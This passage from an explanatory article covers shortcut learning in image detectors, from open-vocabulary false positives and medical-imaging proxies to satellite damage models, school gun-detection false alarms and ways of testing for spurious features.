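Many of the negative regions discussed so far come from images that also contain a target. A *background image* contains none of the categories the detector is looking for. Most images in a security camera's footage or a set of medical scans may be background images, but they are rare in the standard benchmarks. *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf, 2026) points out that nearly every image in COCO and in LVIS, a benchmark with 1,203 categories, contains at least one labelled object. Common set-ups in mmdetection, a popular software package for training detectors, also discard images without boxes.

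This matters a lot for *open-vocabulary detectors*, which look for whatever a text prompt names instead of a fixed list of categories. When a user prompts Grounding DINO, one such model, to find a tractor in a picture of a golden retriever, it draws a box around the dog and labels it "tractor" with high confidence.

To measure how often this happens, Ruis and colleagues used LVIS, where each image comes with a list of categories that the labellers have confirmed to be absent. They prompted the detector with one absent category at a time and counted every detection above the confidence threshold as false. The *background false positive rate* is the average number of false detections per pair of image and absent category, so it can exceed 1. They then raised the threshold until the rate fell to a chosen level, such as 0.05, and computed AP from the boxes that remained on the ordinary prompts.

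LLMDet Swin-B, a recent open-vocabulary detector, has an AP of 0.466 on LVIS by the usual measure. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, it also makes 2.4 false detections per image and absent category. Holding that rate to 0.05 reduces its AP to 0.125:

| Detector | Usual AP | AP at a rate of 0.05 | The same, with attention sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMDet Swin-B | 0.466 | 0.125 | 0.349 |
| LLMDet Swin-L | 0.488 | 0.218 | 0.318 |
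| MM-Grounding DINO | 0.407 | 0.148 | 0.306 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.396 | 0.098 | 0.152 |
| GLIP | 0.333 | 0.180 | 0.229 |
| OV-DINO | 0.349 | 0.316 | – |
| YOLO-World | 0.245 | 0.238 | – |

The first five models are *early-fusion* detectors, which mix information from the prompt into the image features. OV-DINO and YOLO-World process text and image separately and compare the results at the end. They lose little.

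Ruis and colleagues trace the false tractors to this fusion of text and image, not to a texture or any other visual proxy. In the fusion layers, each patch of the image takes in information from the words of the prompt through attention. The shares given to the words must add up to 1. With scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the share of word j is

exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sₖ)

If "tractor" were the only word, its share would be 1 no matter how badly it matched the patch. The dog's features would then contain information about tractors, which could lead the last stage of the detector to report a tractor. This does little harm in training, because every image contains at least one of the named categories, and that category stands out from the rest.

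Other results also suggest that the detector finds real objects and labels them with whatever name the prompt supplies. Adding the name of something in the picture, such as "grass", to the prompt usually removes the false tractor detection, although the dog looks the same. Common and rare categories both produced an average of 2.3 false detections per image, whereas a visual proxy should affect some categories much more than others. The number of false detections rose with the number of medium and large objects in the picture (a correlation of 0.34).

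The fix is to add neutral tokens, called *attention sinks*, and discard any detection assigned to them. A sink can be, for instance, the average of all the word vectors in the model's vocabulary. If a sink scores 2 and "tractor" scores 0, the tractor's share falls from 1 to 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12. This requires no retraining. For LLMDet Swin-B, AP at a rate of 0.05 nearly tripled and the usual AP rose slightly, though some other models lost a few points. Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, where adding an empty string as an extra category suppressed many of YOLO-World's false detections of cowpea flowers. YOLO-World isn't an early-fusion model in the sense used by Ruis and colleagues, so a "none of these" option may help for more than one reason.

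Attention sinks would probably not help with a visual proxy. Most of the remaining errors were confusions between similar things, such as a Labrador detected as a cocker spaniel or an ordinary pumpkin as a jack-o'-lantern. Detecting a leopard-print sofa as a leopard would be the same kind of error, because the sofa's spots match what the detector has learned about leopards.

Training with more categories that are absent from the image helps, but mainly for those categories. Grounding DINO had been trained on COCO. When Ruis and colleagues tested it with COCO's categories, its AP fell only from 0.546 to 0.413 at a rate of 0.05. With the LVIS categories it fell from 0.396 to 0.098, even though both benchmarks use the same photographs. Its developers later trained newer versions with many more negatives, yet one still detected a red panda as Jenga blocks.

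*SAM 3* (2025) describes a model that outlines everything matching a short phrase, and applies hard negative mining to the phrases. The hard negatives are phrases for things that are not in the image but that an earlier version of the model found there anyway. Using more of them per image improved the model on every measure, especially in judging whether the named thing was present at all. However, *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that the model often locates camouflaged objects correctly, but its separate presence score then suppresses the detection.

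### Training on look-alikes

If the pool lacks look-alikes, researchers can add them. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) used a language model to list things that resemble each of a detector's categories but don't belong to it. They collected about 2,000 pictures of these things and fine-tuned the detector on them and its original training data, treating everything in the new pictures as background.

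They tested detectors trained on BDD-100K, a set of driving scenes, and on PASCAL VOC. The test pictures were not driving scenes but 2,000 general photographs from Open Images, half with objects similar to the known categories and half with very different objects or none. Any detection in them counted as false. The researchers also tried a filter that rejects a detection if its features lie far from those of known objects. The table adds up the false detections in both halves:

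| Detector and training data | Original | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, driving | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 |
| Faster R-CNN, driving | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 |
| RT-DETR, driving | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 |
| YOLOv10, VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 |
| RT-DETR, VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 |

The headline 91% reduction in YOLOv10's false detections on the driving task comes from fine-tuning and the filter together. Fine-tuning alone removed 84% and lowered mAP by about one percentage point. All these counts use a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25, so part of the reduction may come from a general fall in confidence, which would barely affect mAP. However, recall on small and heavily hidden objects stayed about the same, which suggests that the detector did not simply become less confident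 about everything.

Even loosely related look-alikes helped. In a separate comparison, the original YOLOv10 made 770 false detections on the similar objects. Fine-tuning with the candidates whose names were closest in meaning to the known categories cut this to 143, and using the most distant candidates cut it to 226. Much of the gain may therefore come from showing the detector varied pictures that contain no target, so the method might also help against proxies that nobody has anticipated. The backgrounds in the added pictures matter too. If some show animals among trees, they provide evidence against the rule "foliage means bird", even if nobody suspected the detector of using it.

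YOLOv10 seems to have learned this rule from PASCAL VOC. It often reported birds in green scenes with trees, and maps of its feature activations were strongest on the vegetation. After fine-tuning, the maps for ordinary pictures concentrated more on the objects. These maps show only where features are active, so they are weaker evidence than removing the trees and measuring the change in score. The proxy persisted even with fine-tuning and the filter, and the detector labelled a monkey on grass "bird" and an offshore drilling platform "boat".

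Once people know about a particular error, they can reduce it substantially with a few examples. The driving detectors tended to report pedestrians in pictures of horses. Fine-tuning on 100 horse pictures reduced these false reports on 900 other horse pictures from over 1,000 to roughly 300. In a test of different sample sizes, the benefit levelled off after about 200 pictures.

### When the "unknown" objects are known

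Counting every detection as false works only if the test images contain no targets. Wu, He and colleagues checked a widely used set of 1,852 images that were supposed to show only unknown objects. With the help of a detector trained on more than 500 categories, they found known objects, such as cars, in 104 of them. Known objects made up 12.75% of the tested detectors' detections in this set for PASCAL VOC and 13.77% for BDD-100K. The benchmark counted these correct detections as errors. For filters set to keep 95% of known objects, this inflated the share of unknown objects that seemed to get through by 9.9 and 5.6 percentage points, respectively.

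Collections of supposedly empty scenes also contain unlabelled objects. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (2026) checked 200 images from BG-20k, which researchers often describe as background-only, and found recognisable foreground objects, such as dolphins and roses, in 36% of them. Using such images as negatives could penalise correct detections, as missing labels do.

Cleaning them automatically risks discarding useful images. To build their new test and training sets, Wu, He and colleagues ran another detector, YOLOE, and discarded every image in which it found a known category. This removes forgotten cars, but also any look-alike that YOLOE mistakes for a known object. If YOLOE took the leopard-print sofa for a leopard, the sofa would be missing from both sets, and the cleaned test would be worst at exposing reliance on the proxies that the two detectors share. A person could recover these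 cases by checking the discarded images.

### Empty pictures of a river

In *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris*, Grimmer, Wenger and colleagues (2025) tested how many background images a training set should contain, using litter in a river near Strasbourg. They threw bottles, bags and wood into the water in front of two fixed cameras. They then trained two YOLO models on the pictures, with empty pictures of the river making up 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the training set.

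Both models did best at 20%:

| Model | Share of empty images | Precision | Recall | mAP (IoU 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-n | 0% | 0.551 | 0.508 | 0.488 |
| YOLOv8-n | 20% | 0.704 | 0.582 | 0.618 |
| YOLOv11-m | 0% | 0.491 | 0.529 | 0.536 |
| YOLOv11-m | 20% | 0.704 | 0.630 | 0.648 |

Above 20%, recall and mAP declined and false detections rose again. Grimmer and colleagues conclude that too many empty images make a detector overcautious. That would explain the lower recall but not the rise in false detections, since an overcautious detector should make fewer of them.

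The test design may explain the increase. The researchers added empty images to the test set in step with the training set, from none at 0% to 393 at 40%, so the later models had more empty water where they could make false detections. The improvement up to 20% is more convincing because false detections fell even as the test set grew, but the rise afterwards is harder to interpret. The researchers also trained each model only once at each setting, so 20% is a reasonable starting point for a similar river camera rather than a general rule.

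The dates of the pictures are a more serious problem. All the pictures with objects come from 4 March 2025, while the empty ones come from 10 and 20 February, one cloudy day and one sunny day. Anything that distinguishes the March pictures, such as the angle of the light or the colour of the water, therefore also predicts an object. A model could use this to detect nothing in the February pictures without learning to tell a bottle from a reflection. The open water in the March pictures also provides negative examples, which limit this effect but can't rule it out, because the test set has the same split between dates. Empty pictures taken on 4 March, before the first bottle went in, would have avoided the problem.

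## Which proxies have been found in medicine, satellite imagery and security?

In the river pictures, the models could have used the date as a proxy for litter, but no experiment checked whether they did. For several medical and satellite datasets, researchers have tested this by changing the suspected proxy and measuring the effect on the predictions. News reports of a detector mistaking a bag of crisps for a gun are weaker evidence, because they describe an error without testing its cause.

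### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of inpatients too ill to travel to the radiology department. The program that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

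The researchers measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. Chance scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A rule can score well on these data without using the lungs, because about 91% of the pneumonia cases at Mount Sinai and NIH came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from NIH. If a rule ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ties count as half, its AUC is the average of those two shares, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on their test images.

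The networks had these AUCs:

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the mixed test, but within each hospital it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Its advantage must therefore come from pairs of images from different hospitals, where knowing the hospital helps. Because this cue made the mixed test easier, the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is less informative than it looks. The Indiana score was still the best of the three networks, though Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

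A second experiment isolates the cause better. The researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. Only the difference between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both, mixed | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
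| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of the label, scores rose on the mixed test and fell in Indiana. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because the margins of error for Indiana are wide.

Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 cells in the final feature map were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% confidence.

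Even a network trained at a single hospital may learn shortcuts. One network distinguished images taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without error across 6,254 images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a network could use the department as a proxy for the disease. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that one stored its images with black and white reversed.

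Zech and colleagues also warn of a proxy that could work at every hospital. Many of NIH's X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest tube, which is the treatment. A detector that relies on the tubes might score well and still miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

In 2020, many teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) recreated this set-up with 408 positive X-rays that others had gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negatives from the 112,120 NIH images.

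The network did very well on held-out images but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. The same drop occurred when a network was trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original ones, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. But the negatives were from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups dated from different periods. Simpler networks showed the same drop. It also appeared when a Spanish image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, so mismatched labels are an unlikely explanation.

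To find the proxies, DeGrave and colleagues first made maps of the pixels that most influenced the predictions. These often highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark left and right, the corners of the image and the patient's shoulders. The researchers then edited the images:

- When they put a marker typical of the positive collection on a negative image, the odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million. Only 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect.
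- The opposite swap divided the odds by about 280, which none of 1,000 random patches matched.
- Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive collection, multiplied the odds by about 700.

These figures describe individual images, so they show that the network used markers and position, but not how often its answer depended on them. The lungs also contained usable evidence. When the researchers trained a separate network to make negative X-rays look positive, it changed the lungs as well as the markers.

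Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that a team audited hundreds of models and found that the choice of architecture mattered much less than the data. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, examined the datasets themselves, using networks that each detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast, to test whether that property alone could separate positives from negatives. It could in COVIDx, a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This rules out only the tested properties as proxies in those three collections. A systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major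 reason.

### Ink beside a mole

The skin-cancer network mentioned earlier, which relied on doctors' ink marks, was a commercial product approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 close-up images of skin growths. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, photographed 130 moles before and after marking the skin beside them with a violet surgical pen. They then cropped the pictures to remove the ink:

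| Images | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles reported as melanoma | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 | 0.993 |

This test isolates the effect of ink unusually well because it used the same moles with and without it. False detections more than tripled with the ink. The AUC fell much less, so the network still ranked most melanomas above most harmless moles, but the ink raised the scores of many harmless moles above the threshold. The absence of ink cannot explain why cropped pictures gave better results than unmarked ones. Cropping may have removed other distractions or made the mole larger.

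Winkler and colleagues suggest that doctors had marked melanomas with ink more often than harmless moles in the training images. They did not confirm this in the training data, so the explanation for the ink's effect is less certain than the effect itself.

*Ensuring medical AI safety* reports that plasters appear mostly beside harmless growths in collections of skin images, which has led models to associate a plaster with a harmless result. This association could cause a detector to miss a melanoma, whereas a false detection leads to an unnecessary examination.

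### More recent medical cases

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) covered the clinically relevant part of each image before classifying it. They trained convolutional networks on PadChest, which supplied the Spanish negatives in the COVID-19 study. Every network still scored above chance, whichever way they masked the images, so the rest of an X-ray contains information about the diagnosis. But a network that can use the surroundings when the lungs are hidden might depend on them much less when the lungs are visible.

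*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* tested the scanning device as a proxy for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. Photoacoustic imaging sends light into tissue and records the sound it produces. In one training set, disease and device had a correlation of −0.5. If disease and device were each evenly split, this would mean that 75% of the patients but only 25% of the healthy people were scanned on the same device. The network trained on these data did well only when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one, and its AUC dropped sharply as the correlation changed. A network trained without the correlation performed steadily across the test sets.

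### Buildings judged by their neighbours

After a disaster, aid organisations use satellite pictures to find damaged buildings, and networks can grade the damage by comparing pictures from before and after. Earthquakes, fires and storms usually damage whole streets, so the condition of nearby buildings is a good guide to the condition of any one of them. In *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models judge the building or its surroundings. Some of the models were convolutional, and others used transformers or newer designs.

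The main dataset, xBD, covers 19 disasters and has 53,850 labelled buildings in its test set. For 80% of these, at least three quarters of the neighbours within about 30 metres had the same level of damage as the building itself. The models graded 94–96% of these buildings correctly. However, they detected only 50–68% of the damaged buildings that had fewer than a quarter of their neighbours damaged. Such buildings make up 1.3% of the test set, so a model could miss all of them and lose little overall accuracy.

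Isolated damage might simply be harder to see. The researchers therefore cut out damaged buildings from damaged areas and pasted them, with their pixels unchanged, onto open ground among intact buildings. They also moved intact buildings into heavily damaged areas, with 500 buildings for each direction. The table leaves out floods and compares seven of the nine models with one that sees only the building and a rim 4 pixels wide:

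| Test | Seven existing models | Model that sees only the building |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged building among intact ones: reported as damaged | 11–23% | 90–91% |
| Intact building among damaged ones: reported as damaged | 73–87% | 4–5% |
| Building removed from damaged area: empty spot reported as damaged | 56–89% | – |

Pasted edges could again mislead a model. If they look like damage, they could explain why the model falsely reported damage among damaged buildings. They could not explain why it missed damage among intact ones, whereas the surroundings explain both errors.

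Guo and colleagues extend this conclusion to all nine models but report the relocation test for only seven. The other two, which receive each building's outline as extra input, detected 63% and 56% of the isolated damaged buildings, so knowing which building to judge did not help much.

The model that sees only the building still missed 38–46% of isolated destroyed buildings, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in destroyed areas, so the neighbourhood is not the only cause of the misses. Isolated damage is rare in the training data, and it may look different from widespread destruction, where debris covers the ground.

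Floods are an exception because the labelling rules count water around a building as damage, so the surroundings are part of the intended category. Restricting a model to the building lowered its *macro-F1*, a score that combines precision and recall and gives each damage level equal weight, by 0.09 on floods but only 0.01 on other disasters.

To reduce the reliance on neighbours, Guo and colleagues combined each model with two small networks. One takes only the building as input, while the other also takes the surroundings, which in half of its training examples came from a different building. The three sets of probabilities are multiplied, so one confident prediction can outweigh the other two. The share of intact buildings reported as damaged after a move fell from 73–87% to 27–44%, and overall scores rose slightly. By contrast, a model retrained on pictures with a single damaged building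 pasted in found 88% of such pasted buildings, but did no better overall on real buildings that differ from their neighbours.

How much this matters depends on the disaster. Excluding floods, only 10% of the damaged buildings in xBD stood in mostly intact surroundings, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes.

### How the proxies entered the data

These cases differ in where the link between proxy and category came from:

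| Proxy | Intended category | Source of the link | How researchers exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Pneumonia | Two hospitals with very different rates and labelling rules | Changed the difference in rates |
| Markers, patient's position | COVID-19 | Positives and negatives from separate collections | Tested on new hospitals, then edited images |
| Ink | Melanoma | Probably doctors marking suspicious moles | Photographed the same moles with and without ink |
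| Scanner | Artery disease | Patients and healthy people scanned on different devices | Changed the link in the test data |
| Neighbouring buildings | Damage | Disasters that strike whole areas | Moved buildings |

Better data collection could have prevented most of these links, for example by having each hospital supply both positive and negative X-rays. It could not have removed the link between neighbouring buildings, which exists in the world and would appear even in a perfectly representative dataset.

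In each case, researchers found the proxy because they looked for it. High scores on held-out images had not revealed it, and the skin-cancer product was already approved when Winkler and colleagues tested it. The researchers' access to the systems also determined what they could learn. Zech and DeGrave trained their own networks, so they could trace a proxy back to the training images. Winkler's team was testing a finished product and could only infer where the association came from. Outsiders know even less about the detectors that schools use to look for guns.

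### A bag of crisps and a clarinet

On 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn handcuffed four students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a camera system mistook a bag of Doritos for a gun. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, recounts the events as described in the students' lawsuit. The system, made by Omnilert, searches footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that resemble firearms. Company staff review alerts above a certain threshold and pass some on to the school.

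According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, school safety officials had looked at the images, seen no threat and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal, who had viewed the original alert, contacted the school's police officer, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. The company's reviewers therefore missed the error and the school safety officials caught it, but police still came because of poor communication. Maryland's inspector general for education found that enlarging the image on a phone could lead users to overlook the cancellation.

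According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. The inspector general attributed the alert to a combination of the student's hand movements and the bag's position and reflective surface. If this is right, a colour or texture typical of crisp packets would not fully explain the alert. Measuring how much each factor contributed would require changing one at a time, as Winkler and colleagues did with the ink.

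A system can also produce false detections when it works as its makers intended. Omnilert told TMZ (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026) that its software is meant to flag anything that could be a firearm and leave the decision to trained staff. This design accepts low precision to achieve high recall. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts then sent to the district required a call to the police. Together, these figures imply that fewer than 4 in 10,000 initial detections required a call. The rate is low partly because guns rarely appear on the more than 7,000 school cameras, and some of the alerts that didn't require a call involved replica weapons.

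In December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after an AI system flagged a clarinet as a gun. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, reports that the system came from ZeroEyes, which trains its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm and has analysts confirm each detection before alerting anyone. The analysts evidently did not catch the error. The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests the student was holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the pose may have misled the analysts as well as the software. ZeroEyes has published little about its accuracy or rate of false detections.

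Home cameras make similar mistakes, and in 2026 one reported brake lights as a house fire. The detector may have relied on colour, since both are red, but brake lights in the dark are also bright, and glare can blur their edges, so it could have confused them with flames for several reasons. Every case of this kind is ambiguous in the same way, because a false detection nearly always resembles the target somehow, and people tend to blame the resemblance they notice first. Establishing a shortcut requires showing that the feature accompanied the category in the training images and that changing it alone changes the prediction.

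Missed detections also need careful interpretation. Omnilert's system missed the gun when a student shot and killed another student at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) cites the company's statement that the gun was never in view of the cameras running the software. If so, the miss is not evidence about which features the detector uses.

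### The tank detector that learned the weather

The best-known story about a proxy is older than all these cases and may not be true. In it, an army, usually the American one, trains a neural network to recognise tanks hidden among trees. The network does well on held-out photographs but fails on new ones. Someone then notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and those without on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

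The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published a version of the tank story in 1992 and called it a legend. They set it in the early days of the perceptron, a simple neural network from the late 1950s. The writer Gwern Branwen later collected many versions and found no first-hand report of the failure. The versions disagree about whose tanks they were and whether the photographs differed in weather or time of day. Engineers did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the 1960s, which may be where the story began, but this does not show that the mistake happened.

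People still tell the tank story because the mistake is plausible and they can use it to explain a shortcut in a few sentences, without statistics. The river pictures and the COVID-19 X-rays have the same flaw as the tank photographs. Anyone can check the COVID-19 case, because DeGrave and colleagues published their code and the sources of their images.

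## Why does ordinary testing miss a proxy, and what reveals it?

In the medical and satellite cases, high scores on held-out images gave no warning of the proxy. Simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose a cow detector reports a cow whenever it finds pasture. Someone tests it on 1,000 held-out images, and in 950 of them cow and pasture agree, meaning that both are present or both are absent:

| Group | Images | Correct answers |
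|---|---|---|
| Cow on pasture | 475 | 475 |
| Neither cow nor pasture | 475 | 475 |
| Cow without pasture | 25 | 0 |
| Pasture without a cow | 25 | 0 |

The detector scores 95%, yet it fails on all 50 exceptions. In a region where cow and pasture agree in only 60% of images, it scores 60%. In general, a detector's accuracy is

q · a + (1 − q) · b

where q is the share of images in which proxy and category agree, a is the accuracy on those images, and b is the accuracy on the exceptions. An i.i.d. test has roughly the same q as the training set. If q is 0.95, b can fall from 100% to 0 and cost only 5 points.

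Now suppose a second detector ignores the pasture and gets 94% of images right in every group. It would score 94% in both regions, but anyone choosing between the two by held-out score would pick the first.

### Scoring each group separately

*Worst-group accuracy* is a detector's lowest accuracy on any group, where each group is a combination of category and proxy, such as "cow without pasture". It is 0% for the first detector and 94% for the second.

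*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports average and worst-group accuracy for ordinary training on two standard datasets. In Waterbirds the proxy is the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the proxy is gender:

| Dataset | Average, weighted as in the training data | Average, all groups weighted equally | Worst group |
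|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| CelebA | 95.3% | 81.2% | 44.9% |

The two averages describe the same networks and differ only in how they are weighted. Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem, but it still depends on which images are in the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) finds that changing the mix of species within the small Waterbirds group noticeably lowers the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods.

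### How many exceptions does a test need?

Even a perfect score on the exceptions means little if there are few of them. If a detector's true error rate on exceptions is p, it gets m independent exceptions right with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the answer is about 3/m:

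| Exceptions tested, with no errors | Error rate still plausible | Estimate from 3/m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

To show that its error rate is below 1%, a detector must therefore classify about 300 exceptions without a mistake. If 5% of images are exceptions, a random test set needs about 6,000 images to include 300 exceptions, and about 12,000 to include 300 of each of the two kinds in the cow example. For an exception as rare as the strawberry-coloured leopard, one in 373, the test set would need about 112,000 images.

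Standard benchmarks often contain too few of the images that would reveal a proxy. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* that CelebA's test set has 9,767 women without blond hair but only 180 blond men. If a network classifies about 45% of those men correctly, the margin of error on that figure is roughly 7 percentage points either way.

In an artificial dataset, researchers can make more exceptions to a proxy. For example, the scripts released with *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) let them change the backgrounds and group sizes in Waterbirds. With real photographs, they have to collect the exceptions, and to do that they must already suspect a proxy.

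### Holding out whole sites

Researchers can test for a proxy without first guessing what it is, as long as they know where each image came from. Shuffling the images before splitting them puts pictures from the same hospital or camera into both the training set and the test set. Researchers can instead leave out all the images from one site, train on the rest, test on the missing site, and repeat this for each site in turn. A proxy that works only at particular sites then stops helping. This happened when the pneumonia networks were tested on images from Indiana and when the animal detectors were tested on images from new camera locations.

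A drop in the score doesn't identify the proxy. A score that holds up is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its strength depends on the number of sites as well as the number of images. By the same calculation as before, passing at three randomly chosen hospitals is compatible with failing at up to 63% of all hospitals. The test also cannot expose a proxy that works at every site, as chest tubes might in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

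### Editing one factor at a time

When researchers suspect a proxy, they can change it and keep everything else the same, as Winkler and colleagues did with the ink beside moles. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, measure the effect of such a change with a *spurious score*. They take images that lack the suspected feature and that the network does not assign to a given category, add the feature, and calculate the fraction that switch to that category. If adding a hospital's tag to 200 X-rays makes 180 switch, the score is 0.9. The researchers treat a network as reliant on the feature if its score is above 0.85, and as free of it if the score is below 0.1 for every category.

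This is the most direct evidence, because only the added feature can have caused the switch. However, each test covers only one feature, so a network that passes several may still rely on an untested one. The edit itself can also cause errors, as the pasted objects in *ContextShift* may have done. Some features are also hard to edit. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner, and pasting a tag onto an image cannot make it look as if it came from a different scanner.

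### Heat maps and the copyright tag

A *heat map* colours each pixel by how much it contributed to a prediction, so it can suggest what to test. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called *layer-wise relevance propagation*. It starts from the network's score and works backwards, with each unit dividing its relevance R among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

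Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The pixels' relevances add up to the original score.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Their average precision for horses was almost the same, at 80.5 and 81.6. But heat maps showed that the first classifier often responded to the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a copyright tag. After the researchers removed the tag from one of these photographs, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, it detected a horse. The test images carried the same tags, so average precision did not reveal that the classifier relied on them.

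The classifier that used the tag was an older design that summarises small local features and passes them to a support vector machine, though people often tell this story about neural networks. The second classifier was a convolutional network, and removing the tag hardly changed its output. This network had first trained on ImageNet, which may have taught it better features for horses, so the comparison doesn't show that convolution protects against such tags.

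The convolutional network used a different proxy. Its input had to be square, so the researchers filled out oblong pictures by repeating the border pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, the added strips were usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use them. Changing how the strips were filled strongly affected its output.

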